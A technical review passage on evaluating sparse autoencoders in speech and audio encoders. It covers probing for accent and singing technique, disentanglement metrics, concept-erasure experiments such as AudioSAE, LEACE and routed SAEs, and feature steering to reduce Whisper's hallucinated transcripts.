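A score near zero means that the sparse features kept what the classifier needed. Wang and colleagues tried 16 settings per codec, with dictionaries 2 to 20 times as wide as the codec's vectors and a number of active features equal to 5% to 50% of that width. They also split each SAE code in two. One version recorded only which features fired, and the other only how strongly, sorted by size with the identities removed. These are the results for American against British speakers with the narrowest dictionary and the fewest active features, in percentage points:

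| Codec | Dense F1 | Change, full code | Change, identities only | Change, strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 80.20 | −17.25 | −39.06 | −19.64 |
| DAC | 79.74 | −5.59 | −9.80 | −5.00 |
| Mimi | 88.79 | −6.43 | −8.12 | −38.87 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.44 | −4.54 | −7.20 | −23.82 |

The split between which features fire and how strongly they fire is worth copying. If the strengths alone predict accent, as with DAC, a classifier doesn't need to know which features fired, and naming them would explain little of its success. In Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, most of the information is in which features fire. These codecs were trained to imitate the speech encoders WavLM and HuBERT, so speech encoders may behave the same way, though nobody seems to have checked. For EnCodec, a classifier that knows only which features fired gets an F1 of 41%, the same as one that labels every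 speaker American, since 70% of the test speakers are American.

The score measures how much accuracy remains. Wang and colleagues call it a measure of interpretability, which is too generous because the features could all be unreadable. The ranking also depends on the setting. DAC came first in 13 of the 16 settings for this task, but the other three were all at the sparsest level, where SpeechTokenizer lost less accuracy. Wang and colleagues also warn about small codecs, because 5% of EnCodec's width allows only 7 active features, compared with 52 for DAC. An evaluator who compares Whisper-small with large-v3 should therefore report results at equal $k$ as well as at equal percentages.

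### Singing technique and the disentanglement measures

Mariotte and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, ask whether an SAE represents each property in fewer dimensions than the raw activations do. They used HuBERT, WavLM, MERT (trained on music) and AST (trained to tag sounds) to recognise ten singing techniques, such as vibrato and trill, in ten hours of recordings by 20 professional singers. On raw averaged activations, a linear probe reached 73.0% at HuBERT's third layer and 59.8% at its twelfth. WavLM fell from 72.5% at its first layer to 55.0% at its twelfth, so testing only the last layer would have missed much of the information.

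The SAEs had 2,048 features, and the number active at once ($k$) ranged from 512 down to 20. Accuracy changed little over most of that range. For AST, it stayed fairly steady down to about 100 active features and dropped sharply at 20.

They then predicted 88 acoustic measurements, including pitch, loudness and the resonances of the vocal tract, from each representation with a Lasso regression, which pushes most weights to zero. Two measures summarise the result. Informativeness is the share of a measurement's variance that the regression explains ($R^2$). Completeness shows how few dimensions the regression relies on, and in its standard form it is

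$$C = 1 + \sum_j p_j \log_N p_j$$

where $p_j$ is dimension $j$'s share of the total weight and $N$ is the number of dimensions. A regression that uses one dimension scores 1, and one that spreads its weight evenly over all of them scores 0.

The SAEs did not improve informativeness, but they raised completeness above that of the raw activations, especially at higher sparsity. This is the best published sign that SAEs concentrate acoustic properties in speech encoders, though it is weaker than the title suggests. Mariotte and colleagues point out that the rise is expected, because fitting the same information into fewer active units means each unit must hold more of it. The completeness formula may also favor the wider representation, since eight equally weighted dimensions score 0.73 when the total number of dimensions, $N$, is 2,048 and 0.69 when it is 768.

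They picked the ten best measurements separately for each metric, so the ones with high completeness may not be the ones the regression predicts well. Completeness also doesn't measure whether several measurements share a feature. If one feature alone predicted both pitch and loudness, both would score 1, even though the feature mixes them. A separate metric in the same framework tests for this, but they did not report it.

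The number of features also depends on the encoder. Batra and colleagues audited seven audio encoders and found that CLAP-HTSAT, which is trained to match sounds with captions, held the evidence for a label in about eight SAE features on average. The speech encoders spread this evidence over larger sets of features with more mixed meanings.

### The negative results from text, and a reply

The strongest case against SAE probes comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who ran 113 two-class text tasks on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained several kinds of probe on raw activations, kept whichever did best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, this method picked the SAE probe on 14 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also made no meaningful difference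 on average when data was scarce, classes were unequal or labels were wrong, which are the conditions in which readable features might have helped most.

Readable features did reveal flaws in the datasets. One feature, which fires on punctuation, separated human-written from machine-written text with an AUC of 0.82 because the machine-written samples more often ended in a full stop. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found this flaw by running an ordinary classifier over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most.

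*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. When the property is known in advance, a classifier trained directly to detect it has the advantage, because the SAE's code cannot contain any information that the raw vector lacks. The paper argues that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which properties to look for, because they supply a list of candidates. Its example is finding out what makes people click on a headline.

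An SAE can't add information, but its nonlinear step can make existing information easier for a linear classifier to use, so small gains like those for large-v3 are possible. The distinction Peng and colleagues draw between using known concepts and discovering unknown ones fits speech fairly well. Gender and accent are known properties, and a good probe on the raw activations is enough for them. What triggers Whisper's hallucinations is less well understood, and the hundred top-ranked features are candidate answers. Aparin and colleagues used such features for steering. Naming them and testing the names on new clips would be the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that a plain classifier gives only one direction to inspect, whereas an SAE probe splits the evidence into several.

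### Information that is present but perhaps unused

Unlike an ordinary probe result, a good score at small $k$ shows that the information is concentrated in a few features. It still does not show that the encoder's later layers, or Whisper's decoder, use those features. For example, a classifier can predict a speaker's gender from a few dozen features, though gender has little to do with the words in a transcript. Those features may not represent gender itself, since pitch alone would give a classifier most of that accuracy.

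A probe could predict a property perfectly even if that property accounts for only a tiny part of the activations. To measure how much it accounts for, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the probe, using ridge regression to predict the hidden activations of text and speech models, including wav2vec 2.0, from interpretable features. Even a property that accounts for a large part of the activations might have no effect on the output. Testing this requires an intervention, such as deleting the top-ranked features and running the rest of the model.

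## Erasing a property and measuring what else is lost

To erase a property, an evaluator sets features to zero, or discards them, until a probe can no longer predict the property from the remaining features. If ten features held all the information about accent and nothing else, deleting them would erase accent and leave the words, emotion and background noise intact. Speech SAEs rarely separate properties this cleanly, so the evaluator has to measure both how much information about the target property was removed and how much other information was lost with it.

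*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) sets two conditions for an ideal erasure in a model that labels its inputs. Every input that used to get the erased label must get a different one, and all other inputs must keep their labels.

The first condition is too weak for a probe. A gender probe that is wrong about every speaker meets it, but reversing its answers would give every speaker's gender. The goal is chance-level accuracy, which is 50% for two equally common classes.

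### Drawing the side-effect curve

1. Rank the features by how well they separate the target classes, using one set of recordings.
2. Set the top-ranked features to zero, say 50 at a time.
3. After each step, train a new probe for the target on a second set of recordings, and a new probe for every property that should survive.
4. Score all the probes on a third set.
5. Plot the loss of the target against the loss of each other property.

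The reinsertion test needed a frozen probe, but one would be misleading here. It would fail once the features it relied on were erased, even if many other features held the same information. A new probe can learn to use those other features.

To put all the properties on one scale, the evaluator can express each loss as a share of the probe's original advantage over chance:

$$L = \frac{a_{\text{intact}} - a}{a_{\text{intact}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

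Here $a$ is the accuracy after deletion. If the accuracy of a probe for ten equally common speakers falls from 90% to 50%, $L$ is 40/80, or 0.5. A perfect erasure has an $L$ of 1 for the target property and 0 for every other property.

The plot also needs a curve for deleting random features, which should resemble the selected ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, repeats the deletion with 20 random sets of the same size, whose features fire about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. On one task, accuracy was 95.7% after deleting five selected features and 98.3% on average after deleting five matched ones. In a speech SAE with many dead features, deleting an unmatched random set would look harmless because many of its features never fire.

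### Deleting the letter "A"

AudioSAE contains the most detailed deletion experiment on a speech encoder. Aparin and colleagues reused the five-speaker letter recordings and the Fisher ranking from their top-k test on vowels, with the SAE on HuBERT's last layer. This time they removed the top-ranked features first and retrained a logistic regression after each removal. They trained on five of every seven recordings and tested on the other two, balancing speakers and letters across the split.

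They scored each vowel with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect recognition and 0 for guessing. Deleting the first 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, erased "A" almost completely. The other vowels kept an MCC above 0.75 until more than 27% of the features, about 1,660, were deleted. There is therefore a range of roughly 500 features over which "A" is nearly unrecognisable but the other vowels can still be recognised.

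Erasing "A" requires removing 19% of features, and the other vowels begin to degrade at 27%. In the abstract, these figures appear as "removal of only 19-27% of features to erase a concept", which sounds as though some concepts require 19% and others 27%. A wider gap between the two thresholds would be better, whereas a wider range across concepts would only mean that some are harder to erase.

An MCC of 0.75 is also consistent with some damage. In a test with ten recordings of "E" and 40 of other vowels, a classifier would score 0.75 if it identified eight of the ten and mislabeled two of the 40 as "E".

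The number of features that must be deleted to erase a property depends heavily on the classifier. The figure of 1,152 comes from a logistic regression with no penalty on large weights. With the standard penalty, deleting 160 to 400 features was enough, fewer than the same classifier required with HuBERT's raw activations. That comparison favours the SAE, but Aparin and colleagues warn that the penalty may prevent the classifier from using information that is still there, so they prefer the version without a penalty as the stricter test.

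There are also more features than training recordings, a problem the paper acknowledges. The 5:2 split is consistent with seven recordings of each letter per speaker, which would give 125 training recordings of vowels. At the 19% mark, 4,992 features remain. A classifier with that many weights can fit almost any set of 125 labels perfectly, so it may fail on the test recordings because it overfitted, even if the features still identify the vowel. More speakers would help, as would choosing the strength of the penalty by cross-validation at every step.

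### Why accent took 2,000 features

Erasing accent required deleting about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to redundant cues. A listener can recognise an accent from individual phonemes, rhythm or intonation, so deleting the features for one cue leaves the others.

Redundancy also explains how one or two features can be enough to recognise a vowel when erasing it takes over a thousand. Top-k probing counts the features that suffice, while deletion has to remove nearly every feature that carries a trace of the property. Suppose that, after the best features are gone, 400 weak ones remain. Each separates two equally common accents by only $\delta = 0.2$ standard deviations, and their errors are independent. A probe that combines $n$ of them has an accuracy of

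$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One such feature gives 54%, barely better than guessing, but all 400 together give 98%. The evaluator would have to delete 394 of them to bring the probe below 60%.

Aparin and colleagues conclude that information is more redundant and more widely distributed in speech than in text, where deleting a few dozen SAE features can remove gender or occupation. They may be right, but the number of deletions needed also depends on the dictionary, the number of classes and the probe. Their figures for vowels and accent are hard to compare even with each other, because the vowel classifier used the remaining features directly, while the accent classifier used the 768-number vector decoded from them.

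The accent experiment also provides only half the data needed for a side-effect curve. Deleting ranked features lowered accent recognition faster than deleting random ones, but the study reports no scores for gender, emotion or noise after deleting the accent features. Deleting a third of the dictionary could well have lowered all three scores. Testing this would require only new probes, because the SAE and the ranking already exist.

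### Linear erasure on the raw activations

An evaluator can also erase a property without an SAE. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant answer if and only if every class has the same average vector. The method makes the class averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $W$ "whitens" the vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the directions correlated with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. For two classes whose averages differ by $\delta$, and vectors with an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula becomes

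$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

so every vector moves along the line between the two averages. Suppose the vectors have two numbers with an overall average of zero, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1. Gender shifts only the first number, so $\delta = (1, 0)$. LEACE then replaces the first number with the second, and $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. Setting the first number to zero would also remove the gender difference, but it would change the vectors twice as much in mean squared distance, because it would discard the part of the first number that the second one predicts.

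For a two-class property, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. For five accents, it removes at most four of the 768 in HuBERT-base. By comparison, 2,000 features is a lot to delete, and part of that number must come from deleting whole features instead of only the few directions that distinguish the accents.

However, the guarantee covers only the loss functions used to train linear classifiers. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes, a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the group averages are equal. Suppose a score is 1 for 90% of women, −9 for the other 10%, and 0 for every man. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression on that score learns nothing. But a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9.

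Nonlinear methods, including the encoder's own later layers, can also recover the erased property. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied LEACE after every layer of two speech recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. New linear probes on the erased vectors performed close to chance, but a small neural network could still predict the speaker's gender, especially in early layers. After the erased vectors passed through the next early layer, linear probes could again recover gender almost fully. Only the last two layers failed to restore it. In the last four, gender was concentrated in the first and last frames of the recording, which may be why it was easier to remove there.

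Krishnan and colleagues then measured how this affected the transcripts. On LibriSpeech, the WER rose from 2.76% to 2.77% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 2.07% to 2.90% for HuBERT. They call the effects slight, but HuBERT made 40% more errors.

LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit it. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) fitted LEACE to HuBERT's eleventh layer with recordings of 40 LibriSpeech speakers, then trained and tested probes on 40 others. The probes could still partly recover speaker identity after the erasure. They could not when LEACE was fitted to the same recordings used to train them, so an evaluation that reuses its data would have missed the remaining speaker information.

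Fitting LEACE to 1,172 speakers reduced the leak of speaker information only a little when it removed just 40 dimensions. Removing more dimensions, up to 700, steadily reduced the leak. Phone recognition (recognition of individual speech sounds) declined little until about 500 dimensions were removed, and Naowarat and colleagues conclude that removing all linear speaker information would damage it. These results are for raw activations, so they suggest that the redundancy in AudioSAE comes at least partly from the encoder.

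They also trained probes on the part they removed. Some other methods had removed phonetic information along with speaker information, even though phones remained readable in what was left. An evaluator could do the same with an SAE by training probes on the deleted features. If features deleted to remove accent also predict emotion, they aren't strictly accent features, even if the remaining features still predict emotion.

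Another linear method shows how much the apparent success of erasure can depend on the test. *Eta-WavLM* (Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues, 2025) used a separate speaker-recognition network to compute a vector for each voice, fitted a linear prediction of WavLM Large's frames from that vector, and subtracted the prediction. The accuracy of a ten-speaker classifier fell from 82.3% to 55.7%, still more than five times chance. In a two-dimensional plot of recordings by five speakers, the clusters disappeared, so the plot alone would have suggested a far more complete erasure.

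### An SAE with separate groups for words and voice

Deleting features can work only as well as the SAE separates the properties. Guta and colleagues therefore built the separation into training. Their routed SAE assigns every feature to one of two routes. The linguistic route is meant to hold the phones, and the paralinguistic route is meant to hold the speaker's identity, emotion, pitch and loudness. To erase the voice, the evaluator discards the whole paralinguistic route.

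They trained it on WavLM Large and on SPEAR XLarge, an encoder for speech and other audio, using an average of each encoder's layers. The SAE has 5,120 features, of which 256 are active in each frame. In the fixed version, the linguistic route has 4,096 features, with 240 active per frame, and the paralinguistic route has 1,024, with 16 active. In the learned version, features are assigned to routes during training. The assignment is then frozen, and each route gets a quota based on how active its features have been.

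Two kinds of added networks shape the routes during training:

- **Task heads** predict phones from the linguistic route, and speaker, emotion, pitch and loudness from the paralinguistic route. The SAE learns to make these predictions easier.
- **Adversaries** try to predict the wrong properties, such as the speaker from the linguistic route. Training improves the adversary as usual but reverses the sign of the gradient that reaches the SAE, so the SAE learns to make these predictions harder.

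An adversary's failure is weak evidence of erasure, because the SAE was trained against that adversary. Guta and colleagues therefore froze the SAE and then trained new probes. These are the results for WavLM on LibriSpeech, with 251 speakers, so chance is 0.4%. Phone error is calculated like WER, but over phones instead of words.

| SAE | Features used | Phone error (%) | Speaker accuracy (%) | Reconstruction error |
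|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 6.84 | 100.0 | 0.043 |
| Fixed routes | All | 10.58 | 99.6 | 0.113 |
| | Linguistic | 10.68 | 0.8 | |
| | Paralinguistic | 94.81 | 99.6 | |
| Learned routes | All | 9.19 | 100.0 | 0.108 |
| | Linguistic | 9.40 | 14.8 | |
| | Paralinguistic | 80.84 | 99.8 | |

Discarding the paralinguistic route in the fixed version raises the phone recognition error only from 10.58% to 10.68%. But the ordinary SAE has an error of 6.84%, so most of the increase had already occurred in training. The reconstruction error also rose to about two and a half times that of the ordinary SAE. An evaluator who compared only the full code and the linguistic route of the same SAE would miss both increases over the ordinary SAE.

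The training and test sets contain different recordings of the same 251 speakers. Given the results of Naowarat and colleagues, the obvious next step is to test on new speakers. Guta and colleagues did apply the SPEAR version to another corpus without retraining it, as a later section describes.

### What the adversaries contribute, and what they cost

For SPEAR, Guta and colleagues also trained versions without some of the adversaries. The table gives the results for the linguistic route:

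| Adversaries | Fixed: phone error (%) | Fixed: speaker accuracy (%) | Learned: phone error (%) | Learned: speaker accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.02 | 6.2 | 8.94 | 0.6 |
| None | 4.49 | 99.8 | 4.75 | 99.8 |
| All except speaker | 4.63 | 100.0 | 5.00 | 99.8 |
| All except phone | 11.01 | 1.6 | 9.90 | 0.6 |

Without adversaries, the speaker can be identified almost perfectly from the linguistic route. The task heads train the SAE to put the wanted information into a route, but not to keep other information out, so sparsity and labels are not enough to erase speaker information here.

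The speaker adversary also causes most of the damage to phone recognition. In the fixed version, adding it raises the phone error from 4.63% to 10.02%. The phone adversary does not cause similar damage to this route and acts on the paralinguistic route instead. There, the learned version had a phone error of only 12.36% without any adversaries, low enough to recognise most of the speech, and 80.26% with all of them. The fixed version already had an error of 66.64% without adversaries, probably because 16 active features leave little room for phones.

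These results give only the two endpoints of a side-effect curve. Training several SAEs with different adversary strengths would give the points between them and might show that most of the speaker information can be removed before phone recognition gets worse.

### Emotional speech is harder to separate

Guta and colleagues trained other models on MSP-Podcast, a collection of emotional speech from podcasts. It has emotion labels, and the recordings are more varied than audiobooks. The linguistic route kept much more of the voice here:

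| Encoder and features used | Phone error (%) | Speaker accuracy (%) | Emotion recall (%) | Pitch correlation | Energy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, ordinary SAE | 30.86 | 60.79 | 58.94 | 0.592 | 0.962 |
| WavLM, fixed, linguistic | 31.45 | 18.62 | 47.95 | 0.077 | 0.803 |
| WavLM, learned, linguistic | 31.90 | 29.19 | 53.56 | 0.211 | 0.895 |
| SPEAR, ordinary SAE | 32.37 | 61.74 | 65.25 | 0.578 | 0.944 |
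| SPEAR, fixed, linguistic | 30.58 | 20.67 | 51.71 | 0.118 | 0.781 |
| SPEAR, learned, linguistic | 35.01 | 32.29 | 60.26 | 0.236 | 0.833 |

The emotion score is recall averaged over the emotions, so a common emotion doesn't dominate. With 700 speakers, chance is 0.14%, so even the lowest speaker accuracy, 18.62%, is about 130 times chance. Emotion recall drops by only 5 to 14 percentage points. Pitch is nearly gone in the fixed versions, but energy (roughly, loudness) is still easy to predict.

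Some of the remaining energy information may be impossible to remove without losing the phones, since vowels are louder than most consonants. An evaluator could check this by predicting energy from the correct phone labels alone. If the correlation were already about 0.8, the linguistic route would hold little energy information beyond what the phones imply, but if it were 0.4, the erasure would have missed a lot. The same comparison would help with emotion, because some words are more common in angry speech than in neutral speech.

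Guta and colleagues also used their own probes to test the linear method of Ruggiero and colleagues. The next table gives the WavLM results as the loss $L$, treating a phone error of 100% as chance. It compares the routed SAEs with the ordinary SAE, and the linear method with raw WavLM.

| Method | LibriSpeech: speaker loss | LibriSpeech: phone loss | MSP-Podcast: speaker loss | MSP-Podcast: phone loss |
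|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routes | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Learned routes | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Linear subtraction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The routed SAEs remove far more speaker information than the linear method, but also lose slightly more phone information. However, the linear method only reduced speaker classification accuracy on LibriSpeech from 97.35% to 95.41%, whereas Ruggiero and colleagues had measured a drop of almost 27 points on the same encoder. The two evaluations used different classifiers and numbers of speakers, and Ruggiero and colleagues used a single layer. LEACE would be a fairer linear baseline, fitted to the same speaker labels as the adversaries and scored with the same probes.

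### Swapping the voice between recordings

If the routes are separate, an evaluator should be able to combine the words of one recording with the voice of another. Guta and colleagues tried this on SPEAR with 250 pairs of held-out recordings. The recordings in each pair came from different speakers and differed in length by at most 10%. They stretched or compressed the paralinguistic features of one recording to match the length of the other, replaced the other's paralinguistic features with them, and decoded the mixture into a SPEAR vector for each frame. They then did the same with the linguistic features. They evaluated the results with separate phone and speaker classifiers trained on reconstructions without swaps.

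| Route taken from the other recording | Result | Fixed (%) | Learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralinguistic | Phones unchanged | 99.57 | 99.16 |
| | Speaker matches the other recording | 98.00 | 97.20 |
| Linguistic | Phones match the other recording | 99.10 | 98.84 |
| | Phones differ from the original | 94.26 | 94.12 |
| | Speaker unchanged | 96.00 | 96.80 |

The 94% is lower than the 99% above, probably because the two recordings sometimes have the same phone at the same moment, and a successful swap then changes nothing.

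Guta and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the routes have distinct functions. The experiment shows that changing one route changes what the classifiers predict about the corresponding property and very little else, which probing the routes separately could not establish. But the classifiers work on reconstructed SPEAR vectors, and the experiment produced no audio or transcript, so it did not test whether the mixture would sound like the second speaker saying the first speaker's words. A speech recogniser or synthesiser trained on the original vectors might respond to the mixture differently.

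A swap can also succeed without complete erasure. The speaker classifier was trained on reconstructions that contain both routes, so it may rely on the paralinguistic route, where the speaker is easiest to recognise, and ignore weaker traces in the other. Repeating the swaps with the SAE trained without adversaries would show whether the test can detect such traces. If that SAE scored equally well, the swap results would be weak evidence of erasure.

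### When a probe finds nothing

The usual evidence for a successful erasure is a probe that does no better than chance. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (Huo and Dunbar, September 2026) shows that such a result can go wrong in many ways. Huo and Dunbar investigated whether HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 represent words or only the phonemes in them. They fitted a regression that predicts each frame's vector from its phoneme label, then subtracted the prediction, which is roughly the average vector for that phoneme.

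Before the subtraction, a linear probe identified 87% of phonemes in HuBERT's last three layers. Afterwards, a new probe still identified 27–36% in layers 2 to 12, although the most common phoneme makes up only 11.6% of the frames. Huo and Dunbar found that most of the remaining accuracy came from leaving frames in which a single phoneme is a whole word, such as "a", out of the fitting. They had done this to avoid removing word information by accident. With those frames included, accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10. When they instead skipped scaling every dimension to the same variance, accuracy was 55–97% in HuBERT's Transformer layers.

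The subtraction even raised phoneme identification accuracy from 46% to 78% in the output of HuBERT's convolutional layers, which come before the Transformer. This is probably because the method uses the true label of every frame. If the average subtracted for a label is slightly wrong, every frame with that label receives the same small error, which a probe can learn to recognise.

Words could still be read with about 90% accuracy in HuBERT's layers 9 and 10 after the phonemes were supposedly erased. But knowing the word makes the current phoneme easier to guess. A guess would be right about a third of the time for "cat", and one time in six for a six-phoneme word. If words stay as readable with the stricter fit, then a phoneme probe that scores below 16% has missed phoneme information that is still present. A probe could recover it by first identifying the word and then looking up its phonemes,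 which takes more than one linear step.

Trying several kinds of probe reduces this risk, and so does running the erased vectors through the encoder's next layers, as Krishnan and colleagues did. An evaluator can also plant a known signal to find the weakest one a probe can detect. For a gender probe, the evaluator can add a small fixed vector to every erased frame from a female speaker, then shrink the vector until the probe no longer detects it. Any gender information weaker than the last detected signal could still be present.

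## Steering Whisper away from invented speech, and what it costs

In AudioSAE and their hallucination study, Aparin and colleagues changed a few features in Whisper's encoder to stop the model from inventing speech in recordings where nobody speaks. In both studies, stronger steering reduced invented speech further but eventually ruined the transcripts of real speech. The apparent size of the benefit depends on what counts as invented speech.

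### Why Whisper writes text when nobody speaks

Whisper learned from internet audio whose transcripts nobody had checked by hand. Aparin and colleagues explain that silence, noise or music in this audio may have been paired with unrelated text, so the model learned to produce text for such sounds. Like a language model, the decoder also predicts each piece of text partly from the text before it. Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that when the audio gives little evidence, the decoder produces fluent stock phrases such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli cites Koenecke and colleagues (2024), who found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts from a collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder. The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses.

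Whisper has two internal filters against invented speech. The first uses the probability that the decoder gives to the "no speech" marker. The second uses the average log-probability of the output tokens, a measure of the decoder's confidence in the text. By default, Whisper discards a segment only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1.0 (a typical token probability of about 37%).

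Whisper therefore keeps invented text when it assigns that text a high probability. Suppose it transcribes the hum of a fan as two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The average log-probability is −0.29, so Whisper keeps the text even if the no-speech probability is 0.95.

The hallucination rate in the later study is the share of non-speech clips that get past this rule:

$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,p_i < 0.6 \ \text{ or } \ \ell_i > -1.0\,\right]$$

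Here $p_i$ is the no-speech probability of clip $i$, $\ell_i$ is its average log-probability, and the bracket counts 1 if either condition holds.

### Shifting features while the encoder runs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Label non-speech clips by whether they get past the filters, and train a logistic regression to predict the label from the SAE features, as in the section on top-k probing.
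2. Keep the $k$ features with the largest weights, positive or negative.
3. When Whisper processes a new recording, lower the features with positive weights and raise those with negative weights in every frame.
4. Decode the changed features, put the result in place of the encoder's vector, and let the rest of the model run.

Every clip in the first step is non-speech, so the classifier never learns which features matter for transcribing real speech. A feature that responds to speech-like noise could get a large positive weight, and lowering its activation might damage transcripts of real speech. Excluding features that are often active on speech before choosing the top $k$ could reduce this risk.

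Aparin and colleagues compare two ways of making the shift. Let $s_j$ be −1 for a selected feature with a positive weight, 1 for one with a negative weight, and 0 for every other feature. Let $\bar z_j$ be the feature's average activation on a reference set. The additive and multiplicative rules are

$$z'_j = z_j + \alpha\, s_j\, \bar z_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad z'_j = z_j\,\alpha^{s_j}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Here are three made-up features in one frame, with an $\alpha$ of 3 for the additive rule and 1.5 for the multiplicative rule:

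| Classifier weight | Average activation | Activation in this frame | After additive shift | After multiplicative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Positive | 0.4 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The multiplicative rule can't switch on an inactive feature, because the feature's activation is zero and stays zero when multiplied. Only about 50 of Whisper-small's 6,144 features are active in an average frame, so most of the selected ones are probably off. In the tuning runs on Whisper-small, the additive rule reduced hallucinations more at small $k$, while the multiplicative rule raised WER less at large $k$. The team chose the additive rule, which can make a feature's activation negative, as in the second row, although SAE activations are normally zero or positive.

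The additive rule is also simpler than it looks. The decoder is linear, so the steered vector is

$$\hat x' = \hat x + \alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}(s\odot\bar z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The last term is the same in every frame, whichever features are active there. (If the SAE works on vectors scaled to unit length, as in AudioSAE, the shift grows or shrinks with the length of the frame's vector, but its direction stays fixed.) Steering raw activations also adds a constant vector, usually the difference between the average activations of two groups of clips. SAE steering therefore differs from raw steering in only two ways: it builds the constant vector from a few decoder directions, and it replaces $x$ with the imperfect copy $\hat x$.

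The second difference is avoidable. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of language models, computes the SAE's reconstruction error and adds it back after the shift. The result is $x + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}(s\odot\bar z)$, which differs from the original vector only by the steering term. Neither Whisper study includes this step in its formula, so their results combine the effect of steering with the effect of replacing the original vector with its SAE reconstruction.

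### The first experiment, on Whisper-small

In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues counted a non-speech clip as a false detection if its no-speech probability was below 0.5, ignoring the other filter. They added or subtracted $\alpha$ without multiplying it by the feature's average activation, so their steering strengths aren't comparable with those in the later study. The table gives false detections on three non-speech collections and WER on LibriSpeech clean. They used the collection in brackets to choose the features or compute the raw vector.

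| Setting | MUSAN (%) | FSD50K (%) | WHAM! (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 33 | 27 | 51 | 5.1 |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 31 | 24 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Raw vector, strength 3 (MUSAN) | 20 | 15 | 32 | 5.3 |
| 10 features, strength 3 (FSD50K) | 19 | 14 | 24 | 5.4 |
| 100 features, strength 1 (FSD50K) | 12 | 9 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 100 features, strength 3 (MUSAN) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 13.9 |
| 100 features, strength 3 (FSD50K) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 98.4 |

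Steering 100 features at strength 1 cut average false detections from 37% to just under 12% (0.11 in the paper) and raised WER by 0.4 points. At strength 3, steering the same features nearly eliminated false detections, but the model could hardly transcribe speech.

The headline 70% reduction in false detections is relative to the intact model. Inserting the SAE without steering had already lowered the average false-detection rate to 30%, mostly because of a drop on WHAM!, an effect that Aparin and colleagues say needs further study. Steering then removed a little over 60% of the remaining false detections. The paper is also unclear about which layer they steered, since it is given as the last layer in the main results and the eighth in the appendix.

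The last two rows show that the damage can depend sharply on which features are chosen. Both settings used 100 features at strength 3 and nearly eliminated false detections, but one had a WER of 13.9% and the other 98.4%. The published results don't include strengths between 1 and 3, so it is unclear at what strength the transcripts begin to fail.

Raw steering may also work better than the table suggests. Aparin and colleagues tried raw vectors only up to strength 3, where WER had barely changed, so a stronger setting might have removed more false detections without raising WER too much. However, the raw method was not reliable, since a vector computed from WHAM! raised false detections on WHAM! itself from 51% to 57%.

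### Two model sizes and three English test sets

The hallucination study repeated the experiment with the stricter filter rule and larger test sets. Aparin and colleagues tuned the strength and the number of features on the last layer, and then applied the same settings to other layers. They chose 25 features at strength 3 for Whisper-small, and 10 features at strength 5 for large-v3. The hallucination rates below come from the same test clips as the study's probing results:

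| Model | Steering | Hallucination rate (%) | LibriSpeech clean WER (%) | LibriSpeech other WER (%) | FLEURS English WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 72.6 | 3.50 | 10.28 | 9.60 |
| | Raw, layer 12 | 65.6 | 3.53 | 8.75 | 8.22 |
| | Raw, layers 9 and 12 | 46.9 | 4.07 | 8.95 | 9.27 |
| | Raw, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6 | 4.98 | 10.76 | 10.34 |
| | SAE, layer 11 | 38.1 | 4.12 | 9.06 | 9.48 |
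| | SAE, layer 12 | 14.1 | 4.45 | 11.34 | 12.38 |
| | SAE, layer 1 | 0.9 | 123.95 | 114.66 | 132.64 |
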